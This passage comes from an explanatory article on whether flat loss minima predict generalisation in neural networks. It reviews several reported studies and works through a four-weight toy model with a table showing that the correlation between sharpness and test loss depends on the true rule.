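The smooth fits are flatter with ReLU but sharper with a Gaussian activation, so the direction of the correlation depends on the architecture. The differences are large enough to matter, but the measurements are hard to interpret. Rescaling the layers can change the Hessian trace of a ReLU network, and Ramasinghe and colleagues judged generalisation by smoothness instead of test loss. The ReLU networks were also probably not at exact minima, because their reported largest eigenvalues, 49,782 for the smooth fits and 257,875 for the rough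 ones, exceed the traces, which is possible only if other eigenvalues are negative.

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a broader test with adaptive sharpness, which removes the rescaling problem. They tested whether sharpness correlates strongly with generalisation, and also the weaker claim that the least sharp models generalise well. To keep the loss surface the same, they compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples.

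Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. A negative correlation means that sharper networks tended to make fewer errors. The networks differed in weight decay, augmentation and dropout, which allowed both sharpness and test error to vary. Scaling every network's outputs to a standard size, which removes much of the effect of confidence, still produced no useful correlation, so confidence is unlikely to explain all of flatness's failures to predict generalisation. Across the whole study, sharpness mostly varied with training settings such as the learning rate, which sometimes helped generalisation and sometimes hurt it.

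Han and colleagues replied in 2025 that it is unclear whether such criticisms apply to relative flatness. The matched comparison by Mason-Williams and colleagues now gives some evidence that they do.

### Correlated runs and tied minima

A correlation across training runs can exist even if many of the minima on the loss surface are equally flat. We can show this by combining the ring with the earlier example of a sparse flattest solution, so that the model becomes

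f(x) = w1²x1 + w2²x2 + w3²x3 + w4²x4.

Let the true rule be y = x1, and let the training inputs be (1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, 1), both with label 1. A perfect fit requires w1² + w2² = 1 and w3² = w4². If t is the shared value of w3² and w4², the trace of the Hessian is 8(1 + 2t) and the test loss is 2w2⁴ + 2t². For each t, the minima form rings on which the trace is constant. The table gives the average, lowest and highest test loss on each ring.

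| t | Trace of the Hessian | Lowest test loss | Average test loss | Highest test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 24 | 2 | 2.75 | 4 |

With small steps, gradient descent keeps both the product w3w4 and the ratio of w1 to w2 at their starting values. Suppose one experimenter varies the starting size of w3 and w4 to produce equal numbers of runs at the three values of t, and draws the direction of (w1, w2) at random. The correlation between sharpness and test loss across these runs is about 0.73. If another experimenter varies only the ratio of w1 to w2, every run has the same sharpness, but the test losses can differ by as much as 2.

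As in the earlier examples, the result depends on the true rule. If the rule is y = x1 + x3 + x4, which gives the same two training labels, the test loss is 2w2⁴ + 2(t − 1)², and the first experimenter's correlation becomes −0.73.

Real experiments show similarly mixed results. When Fan and colleagues held the MNIST data fixed and varied the batch size, smaller batches led to larger basins and higher test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues had found with another measure. Among 50 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the relationship between basin size and test accuracy was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that flatter networks had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy when trained without regularisation, but not when trained with both augmentation and SAM. The researchers warn of Simpson's paradox, in which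 a trend within separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. The link between batch size and flatness may therefore be real, but it doesn't explain why two networks trained with the same batch size generalise differently.
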